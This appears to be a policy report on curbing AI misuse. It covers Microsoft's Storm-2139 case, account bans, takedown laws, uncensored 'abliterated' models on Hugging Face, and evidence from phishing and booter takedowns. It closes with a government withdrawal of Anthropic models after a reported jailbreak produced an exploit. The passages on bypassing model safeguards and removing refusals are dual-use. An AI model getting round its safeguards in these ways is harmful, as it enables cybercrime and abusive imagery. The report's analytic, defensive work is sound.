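In December 2024, Microsoft also sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the network collected customers' login details that were exposed in public sources and used them to access accounts on its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. It says members then bypassed the safeguards and resold access, with instructions for making harmful content, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divided the network into creators who made the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images.

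The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the US, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

The lawsuit could shut down the resellers' website, whereas closing the stolen accounts would have left it running and hurt the customers who owned them. Legal action also threatened the sellers' anonymity, and Microsoft reported that some members began blaming one another after the seizure. That suggests the group was disrupted, but it doesn't show how long the disruption lasted or where the buyers went. A US judgment would also be hard to enforce against someone in Iran.

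### Privacy, appeals and identity checks

To find patterns of abuse, a provider has to keep and examine records of what people do with its model. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a model's training does, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. Some of the people affected may not know they are using the model. Anthropic says that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic's investigation exposed private material from those customers, including internal company documents and working passwords.

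Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not retain their conversations. This protects confidential work but removes evidence. The virology platform used such a service to hide its content, and its users could still reach Claude that way after the ban. Keeping only account details, such as payment and network data, would be less intrusive than keeping conversations and might still reveal linked accounts, but it would not show whether a user was testing a network's security or stealing from it.

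Innocent users also need a way to challenge a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives these figures for July to December 2025:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 3.6% of bans |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 3.3% of appeals |

The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so most may have nothing to do with crime. Anthropic overturned 0.12% of all bans, but the error rate could be different because most banned users never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 47,000 bans would have been mistakes. The real number could be lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher, since Anthropic reviews its own decisions and may reject valid appeals.

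An identity check is a milder response to a flag than a ban. Anthropic can require one when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In the example with a million users, checking every flagged user would mean asking 19,998 innocent people and 99 offenders for identification. If 5% of the innocent users could not or would not comply, about 1,000 would lose access, or about ten for every offender flagged. That is still far better than banning all the innocent users who were flagged.

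Criminals can also defeat identity checks. The Russian-speaking extortionist used software to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and complete their automated identity steps. In another scheme, the extortionist sent victims to a copy of a verification site. The victims completed a genuine check, and the extortionist took over the verified session. Checks on new accounts also don't stop criminals from using stolen keys, because the real owner has already passed the check.

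Ansari points out that identity checks are harder for a model provider than for a company that rents out computing for training. The rental company deals with a few large customers over a long period, whereas the provider handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. The provider may know the business that holds the account but not the people who use that business's product. Even so, an identity requirement makes it harder to return after a ban. An offender who might otherwise need only a new email address and a payment card would need another person's identity, or a way to fake one, each time the provider catches them.

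## Removing abusive models, tools and content on notice

An AI provider can close an account based on its own logs. Sites that host other people's images, tools and models often wait for a complaint, because their scans at upload miss much abuse. Under US law, a woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself on a large website can require the site to remove it within 48 hours, but no federal deadline applies to the model that produced the picture.

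### From notice to appeal

A notice must identify the content to be removed and where the platform can find it. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which sets the 48-hour removal deadline, requires a signed request from the person in the picture or someone authorised to act for them. The request must also include contact details and a statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent.

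The platform then checks who sent the notice. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes the Act as a system of request, verification and removal, but the verification can be weak because anyone can type a name as an electronic signature and the Act does not mention identity documents. A stricter check would stop more impostors, but some victims would give up rather than send a passport to the site hosting nude images of them.

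During triage, moderators choose which notices to handle first. A sexual picture of a child, or one that is spreading quickly, should come before a year-old post that nobody visits. Among models, uncensored copies of the most capable ones are the most urgent, because an uncensored copy of a weak model gives criminals little extra help.

Moderators then decide whether the item breaks the law or the platform's own rules. They can usually see what a picture shows, but not whether the person in it consented to its publication. They have to judge what a model can do and what it is for, and neither is visible in the file.

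If they decide against the item, the platform can delete it or disable access to it. Disabling access is often the better first step, because the platform can still restore the item after a successful appeal and police may need it as evidence.

The platform should also look for copies. It can compute a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and find every file with the same hash. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so platforms also use looser fingerprints that match similar pictures. The Take It Down Act requires only reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", so a victim may need to send a new request for a cropped version. Exact hashes work even worse for models, because compressing a model changes most of the file.

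Finally, the platform should tell the uploader what it removed and why, offer an appeal, and keep a record of what it did and when. The Take It Down Act's removal procedure requires none of this. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a general law on online services, requires all of it from most platforms but exempts the smallest companies from some duties, including appeals.

| Step | US Take It Down Act | EU Digital Services Act |
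|---|---|---|
| Notice | Signed request from the person shown or their representative | From anyone; must explain why the content is illegal and where it is |
| Check of the notifier | Signature and contact details | Usually a name and email address; platforms must suspend people who often send clearly unfounded notices |
| Triage | No rule | Notices from officially approved "trusted flaggers" come first |
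| Decision and removal | Within 48 hours of a valid request | Timely, careful and objective; no fixed number of hours |
| Search for copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | No general duty to search |
| Notice to the uploader | Not required | Required, with reasons |
| Appeal | Not required | Free for at least six months, then an outside dispute body |
| Record | Not required | Platforms send their decisions to a public database |

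### What the deadlines cover

India's deadlines are much shorter than the American one. Since 20 February 2026, platforms there have had two hours to remove intimate images published without consent and three hours to remove other unlawful content (Aryan, 2026, *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline*). The three-hour limit, down from 36 hours, starts when a platform receives a government or court notification (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India Slashes Social Media Takedown Window to Three Hours*). The same rules require platforms to label AI content clearly (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*).

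| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Could it reach a model or tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown or their representative | No, intimate images and videos only |
| India, intimate images | 2 hours | A complaint from the person shown or someone acting for them | No, images and videos only |
| India, other unlawful content | 3 hours | A government or court notification | In principle, if the authority finds the model or tool unlawful |
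| EU Digital Services Act | None in hours | A sufficiently precise notice from anyone | Yes, if EU or national law makes the model or tool illegal |

Short deadlines are hardest on small platforms. A company whose moderators work office hours can meet a 48-hour deadline for most requests, but not for those that arrive on Friday evening. To meet a two-hour deadline, it needs someone on duty every night, and that person will rarely have time to ask a lawyer about a difficult case.

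The US duty applies to "covered platforms", which Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*, a summary by the adult industry's trade group, describes as sites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for material from users. The Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate image, so the removal duty includes convincing AI fakes. If a site that shares image models displays a fake nude of a real woman as a sample of one model's output, she could have the sample removed within 48 hours, but the site could go on distributing the model.

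Removing images one at a time also can't keep up with a popular tool. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour at the peak of its misuse in January 2026. At that rate, it would produce about 372,000 in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one. Many of the images Grok produced may not have been explicit enough for the Act to apply.

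Some newer laws therefore address the tools. Kamachee and colleagues describe an Arkansas law of April 2025 that lets the state sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, which turns pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, and xAI has sued to block that law. In *nudify*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but argues that the Minnesota law is far too broad and pretty clearly unconstitutional. The EU began to ban such apps in December 2026, which should make DSA notices against them easier to justify.

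### Hugging Face and uncensored models

When no law makes a model illegal, a notice against it has to rely on the platform's own rules. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed for hacking. In July 2026, the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". These models do not automatically break the policy, because the labels describe a model's safeguards rather than its purpose.

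Hugging Face has acted against at least one such model, a copy of GLM-5.3, but in November Stokel-Walker found similar models still online:

| Model | What its uploader said about it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 copy from a user called Audnai | "Abliterated for offensive cyber" | Removed in early October |
| Another GLM-5.3 copy from Audnai | Abliterated; refuses 7.5% of harmful requests | Online, but users must accept conditions |
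| Kimi K3.1 copy from Audnai | Unrestricted | Online |
| GLM-5.3 copy from a user called dealignai | "Built for offensive cybersecurity"; tested by generating working ransomware and password-guessing tools | Online |

Any reading of the policy that excludes the first model would probably exclude the last one too. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. Perhaps nobody had reported the others, or a moderator accepted that offensive security is a legitimate profession. A published reason for each decision, of the kind the DSA requires, would show which explanation is correct.

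The main defence of these models is that removing refusals does not show criminal intent. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, claims that most demand for these models comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Download counts can't confirm or refute this. But Alan Woodward, who criticises the free distribution of such models, accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws.

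People can have legitimate reasons to avoid a model's guardrails. In July, Hugging Face's own security team turned to an open-weight model when the guardrails on hosted ones hindered its work. But a platform can restrict a file without proving that the uploader is a criminal, by judging how much the file would help an attacker. It could then allow a weak uncensored model and restrict a strong one. Hugging Face would have to change its policy to do this, because it bans models by purpose.

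Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of these models do not outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, feels torn. According to 何, Arditi wants researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

In late summer 2026, a startup called Abliteration launched a commercial version of GLM-5.3 for offensive hacking and security testing that still refuses to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm (商傳媒, 2026, *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型*). The product shows that a developer can remove some refusals and keep others, but it removes the ones that matter most for cybercrime. No US federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards, so a complaint about the product would probably have to rely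 on its hosting company's rules.

### Civitai and models of real people

Models that imitate a particular person are easier to judge than uncensored language models, because that person can say whether they consented. Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models, hosted thousands of them. In May 2025 it banned models designed to recreate real people's appearance. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. They also cite a 404 Media report that a card processor stopped handling Civitai's payments.

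A payment firm can refuse a site's business without showing that any model is illegal. That gives the site a strong reason to ban a whole category instead of arguing about each model. The ban also affects harmless uses, such as satire or an actor's authorised likeness, and uploaders cannot appeal to the payment firm.

Many of the models remained available after the ban because users organised an archive of more than 5,000 of them and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Payment firms presumably had less influence there, because the models were free and the site did not depend on them for income.

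In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms that people associate with this kind of abuse and found over 29,000 models. Because one of the terms was "realistic", the figure is a better indication of how many models a moderator might need to check than of how many are abusive.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that removal is worthwhile even when copies survive elsewhere, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill who may not look any further. They cite piracy research which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is loose because a teenager who can't find a model of a classmate has no legal substitute to buy.

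### How lifetime affects the number online

If uploads and removals are steady, the number of abusive items online follows from two quantities:

*items online* = uploads per day × average days online

Halving the time that items stay up therefore halves the number online. If the 6,500 labelled models on Hugging Face had stayed up for a year on average, people would have been uploading about 18 a day (6,500 ÷ 365), which moderators could review by hand. Even at ten times that rate, with ten minutes for each model, reviewing would take 30 hours a day, the work of about four people.

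The number of copies that people have already downloaded behaves differently. The hypothetical figures in the table below assume that people upload 100 abusive models a day, each stays up for the same time, and interest in a model falls by 10% a day. The share of a model's potential downloads that happen before removal is then 1 − 0.9ᵈ, where *d* is the number of days it stays online.

| Days online | Models online | Share of downloads that happen before removal |
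|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6,000 | 99.8% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 96% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 65% |
| 2 | 200 | 19% |

Cutting the time to removal from 60 days to 30 halves the number of abusive models online but prevents only about 4% of downloads, because most people who wanted a model already have it by then. To prevent most downloads, the platform has to act within days. The same is true of intimate pictures that spread quickly, although it still matters to the victim whether strangers can find the picture a year later.

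Legal deadlines for removal start with the notice, so they shorten only the time an item stays online after that. If a victim takes 20 days to discover a picture and the platform then takes 48 hours to remove it, the picture is online for 22 days. A two-hour deadline would cut that by about 9%, to just over 20 days. Helping victims find pictures sooner could do more than shortening the deadline further.

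Re-uploads can cancel the gain altogether. If someone re-uploads half of all removed items, and half of those again after the next removal, each original upload leads to two in total:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

If a platform halved the time each item stayed online, but users began re-uploading each removed item once, it would have as many items online as before. Searching for copies is therefore as important as removing items quickly. But the search works only within one site, and Civitai's models moved to another.

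### False notices and wrongful removal

The Take It Down Act gives platforms little reason to question a removal request. A platform that ignores a valid one risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If the facts make a picture appear to have been published unlawfully, the Act shields a platform that removes it in good faith from liability, even if the picture turns out to be lawful.

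Suppose a moderator thinks a request has only a 10% chance of being valid, and that regulators would impose the maximum penalty for one in a hundred valid requests that the platform ignored. The expected cost of ignoring the request is:

0.10 × 0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $53

A platform loses almost nothing by removing one user's picture, so it may do so even when the request is probably false. This incentive to remove the picture is weaker if regulators accept honest mistakes, which they could do because the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply".

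An impostor could use the Take It Down Act's removal procedure to take down a competitor's lawful adult videos, and someone could use it against a picture that helps document a politician's misconduct. The criminal part of the Act exempts matters of public concern, but the removal procedure does not. Unlike the similar notice system in US copyright law, the procedure does not let uploaders contest a removal or make people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages.

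Platforms can offer appeals voluntarily, and for intimate pictures they can keep the item offline while they consider the appeal. A mistaken removal then delays the uploader, whereas restoring a genuine victim's picture too early could expose the victim again. Wrongly removing a model can affect many more people, because other developers' software may depend on it. Unless the danger is urgent, a platform could let the uploader reply before it removes a model.

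It is unclear how often platforms remove lawful material under the Act, partly because its removal procedure does not require them to publish figures. An independent reviewer could estimate the rate from a random sample of removals. If 20 of 400 were wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. But the reviewer would have to look at the pictures, which would further intrude on the victims.

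### Early enforcement of the US law

The Congressional Research Service explains that the Take It Down Act has a criminal part and a part on platforms. Prosecutors can use the criminal part against people who publish intimate images without consent. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims. The Act's maximum for publishing one image is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child, so Strahler's sentence is a poor guide to what a person would get for publishing a single fake.

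In June 2026, the US Justice Department seized web domains that it said people had used to publish fake nude images and videos of women (TechSpot, 2026, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). Seizing a domain cuts off a whole site without a separate request from each victim, but anyone who still has the files can publish them again at another address.

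The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the part of the Act that covers platforms. The Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. According to the FTC (2026), its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. In September, the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to an official site for reporting platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline.

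Soon after the deadline, the FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It said they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. In its template for the letters, the FTC treats such a site as a covered platform. This puts pressure on some of the worst sites, but only over the pictures they publish. A company could meet the Act's removal duty by adding a request form and acting on every valid request within 48 hours, and still sell the tool that makes the pictures.

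## What takedowns have done to online crime

Removing an abusive site or tool reduces crime only if its users don't switch to another. The best measurements of this come from older kinds of online crime, especially fake bank websites and services that sell attacks on other people's internet connections. In most cases takedowns prevented some crime, but the effect wore off within weeks or months.

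### Fake bank sites

Phishing websites imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords, and banks hire specialist companies to get them removed. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, followed 1,695 ordinary phishing sites that appeared over eight weeks in early 2007, testing each one twice an hour. The median lifetime was 20 hours, but the mean was 62 because a minority stayed up far longer. About 28% lasted more than two days, and one lasted over 17 weeks.

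These lifetimes fit a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values. On the fitted curve, the 28% of sites that stay up for more than two days account for about 81% of the total time phishing sites spent online. Removing every site by the end of its second day would cut the average lifetime from about 60 hours to 25. Removing the other 72% twice as fast would cut it by only about 6 hours. These removal times are nearly twenty years old, but a few overlooked sites could still cancel most of a takedown team's effect today.

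Moore and Clayton also estimated the number of victims from visitor logs and from stolen details that some criminals had left exposed. A typical site caught about 18 people if it was removed within a day, and 8 more for each further day it stayed up. The daily figures are rough because they come from only 20 sites. Even a late removal can protect someone, since one fake PayPal page, hidden on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority, was still collecting responses after a month and a half.

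One gang, responsible for about half of all phishing reports, was much harder to disrupt. It kept up to 20 fake bank sites on hidden servers and used a pool of hijacked computers to relay visitors to them. When a hosting company disconnected one of these computers, the gang's web addresses switched to another. The number of computers it added each day closely tracked the number it lost. All its sites failed together only once in eight weeks. Counting disconnected computers would therefore have made the takedowns look successful even though the fraud continued.

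A year later, Moore and Clayton found one reason for the slow removals. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on a Cambridge security researchers' blog, explains that takedown companies did not share their lists of phishing sites. If the company working for a bank didn't know about a site that a rival had found, the site lasted about five days longer. If it found out late, the delay averaged two days. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, the responsible company did not know about more than a third of the pages that imitated its client banks.

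Using lists from just two companies, Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. That is about twice their 2007 estimate for all losses from ordinary phishing, so the totals probably depend heavily on which sites the researchers know about. An executive at one takedown company, Cyveillance, objected that forced sharing would reward weak competitors and drive out the firms that invest most in detection. This worry about incentives is reasonable, but it isn't evidence against the delays. Banks pay for takedowns, so they could require companies to share and pay them for it.

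### Attacks for hire

Denial-of-service attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell them for a few dollars a month, largely to young people who want to disconnect opponents from online games. Booters are a useful comparison for criminal AI services because both let unskilled customers rent a technical ability.

The number of attacks rises and falls with school holidays and had been growing for years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used an interrupted time series instead. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the trend and the season, then measured how far the real number fell below that. Their model gives each fall a coefficient, *β*, which converts to a percentage:

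*change in attacks* = e^*β* − 1

In December 2018, the FBI seized the web domains of 15 booters. There were 32% fewer attacks than expected in the following weeks (coefficient −0.393). The last column below multiplies each fall by its duration to show how many normal weeks' worth of attacks did not happen.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
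| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over vDOS, a booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter at the time, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a botnet, and other police actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

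Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips first and then matched them to events in the news, which makes a coincidental match more likely than if they had named the events in advance. But differences between countries support their interpretation. After Webstresser closed, attacks fell in the US and much of Europe, but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge, because Dutch police had led the operation.

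*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) independently studied the December 2018 seizures using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon reopened at a new address.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing 49 domains that belonged to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. They seized 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. The reopened sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks.

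The table compares the modelled fall after the December 2022 seizures with the change at Christmas 2021, when police made no comparable seizures.

| Source of attack data | Weekly attacks before and after the 2022 seizures | Modelled change, 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot, another decoy network | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
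| Netscout, a security company: attack types typical of booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own published counts | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

Attacks fell significantly after the 2022 seizures in all four sources, which makes a real effect likely. But in two of the sources, attacks had fallen about as much the year before without any seizures, and Vu and colleagues accept that part of the 2022 fall may have been an ordinary Christmas lull. The May 2023 seizures had no clear effect in any source. All 11 booters that police closed that month came back, including nine that had already returned once.

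### Falls, displacement and lost visibility

When a service closes and its recorded activity drops, its customers may have stopped, moved to a competitor, or moved somewhere researchers can't see. The share that moved is:

*displacement rate* = rise in crime elsewhere ÷ fall at the closed service

If a booter that carried out 10,000 attacks a week closes and other booters then carry out 6,000 more a week, the displacement rate is 60% and total attacks fall by 4,000 a week. A researcher who sees only half of that rise would report a displacement rate of 30% and a fall of 7,000.

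Counting attacks on victims avoids much of this problem, because it doesn't matter which booter sent them. The decoy servers imitate the poorly secured machines that booters use to amplify their traffic, and they record whom each attacker tries to hit, but they miss attacks sent directly by hijacked computers. From March 2019, the attacks recorded by the decoys levelled off while booters' own counts kept rising. Collier and colleagues think booters had switched to direct attacks. With only the decoy data, the researchers could have mistaken a change of method for a lasting fall in crime.

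Vu and colleagues hosted the warning page that replaced each seized site and logged its visitors. About a quarter of the internet addresses visited more than one seized booter, so many customers already knew of alternatives. The seized sites that reopened got little traffic even as attacks recovered, which suggests that most customers went to other services or methods. The two largest booters survived both waves of seizures but didn't grow unusually fast. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* attributes the recovery to various smaller services. After the 2018 seizures, by contrast, one surviving booter took about 60% of the market.

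Evidence is stronger when there is a comparison group. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements, shown only in the UK, telling people who looked for booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on US targets grew faster than before. The two countries share a language and many gaming communities, so something that discouraged attackers generally would probably have affected both. Growth resumed in the UK a few months after the campaign ended. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, making them one of the cheapest interventions with a measured effect.

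### Drug markets, ransomware and forums

Markets for illegal drugs have recovered in much the same way. Collier and colleagues cite a study of Operation Onymous, a police action against several dark-web drug markets. The study found fewer active dealers and somewhat less buying for about two months, but no lasting effect. Police have occasionally taken advantage of users moving to other markets. When they closed AlphaBay, many of its users went to Hansa, which Dutch police were already secretly monitoring.

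Ransomware groups are smaller and more skilled than booters' customers, and police have attacked several parts of their business at once. *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted* (Riehle, 2024) describes an operation in which ten countries took down 34 of LockBit's servers, froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts, closed 14,000 other accounts and arrested two people. Vu and colleagues note that LockBit resurfaced about a week later. However, a group can return without recovering its former strength.

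Research on Dutch police work is more encouraging. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* reports that police disrupted about half of the ransomware groups they targeted. The groups that carried on attacked fewer and less prominent victims. Tom Meurs, who did the research, had unusual access because he spent four years working alongside the police. But without a comparison to similar groups that the police left alone, it is hard to know how many would have broken up anyway.

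The harm from ransomware is also hard to measure. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues highlight the leak pages where groups publish details of their victims. These pages let outsiders follow a group after a police action, but a victim who pays quickly may never appear on one. If police scare a group into keeping a lower profile, the number of victims it lists could fall faster than the number it attacks.

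Closing a forum can have a longer effect than shutting down a seller. People used HackForums' booter section to find booters, compare them and swap advice, and its closure preceded the longest fall that Collier and colleagues measured. Customers moved to separate Discord and Telegram channels, with no central meeting place. But a community that wants to stay together can rebuild. Vu and colleagues cite a hate and harassment forum that recovered a few months after several technology companies tried to shut it down in late 2022.

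### What made effects last

The actions with the longest effects made it harder for customers to find any working service. Closing Webstresser removed the largest booter but left its competitors easy to find, and attacks recovered in three weeks. The effect lasted 13 weeks when HackForums closed the section that advertised booters and 10 weeks when the FBI seized 15 domains at once, but only about six weeks after the larger wave of seizures in December 2022. The importance of easy access fits Vu and colleagues' finding that three quarters of customers visited only one seized site and very few hid their internet address. Most were therefore probably not committed criminals who knew of alternatives.

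Arrests are harder to assess. Booter attacks fell after news of sentences, but the falls were mostly short and differed between countries. Collier and colleagues cite research suggesting that publicity about a harsh sentence may even have increased sales in drug markets. They leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to work, though an operator in custody cannot reopen the site.

Cutting off payments to a criminal service drives away customers more reliably than it closes the business. When PayPal shut the accounts of vDOS, a DDoS-for-hire service, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. vDOS lost revenue but probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators. Hosting companies and domain registrars can close a site, but its operators can move it to another provider. Of the domains seized in December 2022, 88% had a US registrar. The share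 was 69% in May 2023, when police had fewer domains to seize and the operators had been warned.

The evidence for repeating takedowns is mixed. If every wave prevented three weeks' worth of attacks, four waves a year would prevent nearly a quarter of the year's attacks. But the May 2023 wave came less than five months after the first and had almost no effect, perhaps because the less committed operators had already left. Police pressure did seem to change forum users' opinions. They had once dismissed British police as incapable, but by 2023 they talked more about the risk of arrest and warned one another about fake booters run by the police. The Hacker News (2026) reports that authorities seized another 53 booter domains in April 2026.

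No one can say how much each measure contributed to the 2022 result, because police used seizures, arrests, fake booters and advertisements together. Vu and colleagues still see value in brief disruptions, particularly during school holidays. They also argue that limiting these attacks to skilled individuals would itself be a success.

### From websites to AI tools

Underground services that resell hosted AI models are most like booters. Both need a working website, a way to take payments and, often, a larger supplier. Some small booters relied on Webstresser to carry out their attacks and disappeared when it closed. Ten suppliers handled 97% of the automated requests that Vu and colleagues logged at seized booters. An AI provider that closes a reseller's accounts can similarly disable several shops at once. But the small booters that disappeared with Webstresser had accounted for few of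 the total attacks, so counting closed shops would exaggerate the benefit.

A downloaded model is different because it keeps working after its source has gone. Suppose 10,000 people use an abusive image model, 1,000 more start each month, and existing users give it up at a rate of 10% a month. If the model runs only on a website, closing the site stops all 10,000 at once, at least until they find a replacement. If they have downloaded it, removing the source affects only newcomers. If half of those newcomers still find a copy elsewhere, the number of users after *t* months is:

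5,000 + 5,000 × e^(−*t*/10)

After ten weeks there would still be about 9,000 users, and after a year about 6,500. The removal would eventually halve the number of users, but a ten-week study would find a fall of only 10%, even though ten weeks was long enough to capture the whole effect of the 2018 booter seizures. Researchers therefore need to follow model removals for much longer than website closures, or they could wrongly conclude that removal had failed.

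Stable Diffusion, a family of image models, shows how long old copies can remain popular. Its developer, Stability AI, trained the first version on data that included pornography and released it with open weights in August 2022. The company filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2, released that November. Kamachee and colleagues searched the model-sharing site Civitai for sexual content and found at least 179,000 results for version 1 and only 128 for version 2. Users had rejected the safer version, and Stability AI could not make them give up the old one.

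These counts include lawful sexual images, and they accumulate over time, so they don't show how many people still use version 1. Differences other than filtering may also have made version 2 less popular. But Stability AI's users could keep the version they preferred, whereas a company can normally retire an old website when it launches a new one.

The closest case to a takedown is Civitai's ban on models of real people. Some of the models moved to Hugging Face, and Kamachee and colleagues found a separate website dedicated to preserving material that Civitai had removed. These findings don't show how many people followed the models or how many fake images they made afterwards. The researchers' count of 29,000 models, found through suggestive search terms, doesn't show this either, because they made it a year after the ban and had no earlier count for comparison.

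Nudification apps could provide a better test because many run as websites with measurable traffic. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that 34 providers of fake intimate images had over 24 million visitors in September 2023. After an app store removed an app or a payment company dropped its maker, a researcher could compare visits to that app with visits to its competitors and to Telegram groups offering the same service. Victims' reports would help show whether abuse had fallen or moved to tools on people's own computers. None of the booter, phishing or ransomware studies described here followed the users of a nudification app or a criminal AI service after it closed.

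Hacking with a private model is even harder to track. A decoy server can record an attack regardless of which booter sent it, but it is seldom possible to tell from an intrusion whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one. Very large models are a partial exception, because a criminal who runs one on rented hardware and loses access still has the model file but must find another machine, much as a booter must when it loses its host.

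## Government powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model

An order to the developer of a hosted model can cut off all of the model's users at once, whereas a takedown removes one site or file at a time. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

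### The June 2026 suspension

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order did not authorise mandatory licences or approvals.

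By the time of the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the standards agency, NIST, access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order gave security agencies a larger role instead of putting NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, in charge.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write an exploit for one of them.

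The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Anthropic said that day that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

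Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models, notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

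The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. The fix may have inconvenienced programmers more than criminals if other public models could already do the same work.

### Caution or overreaction

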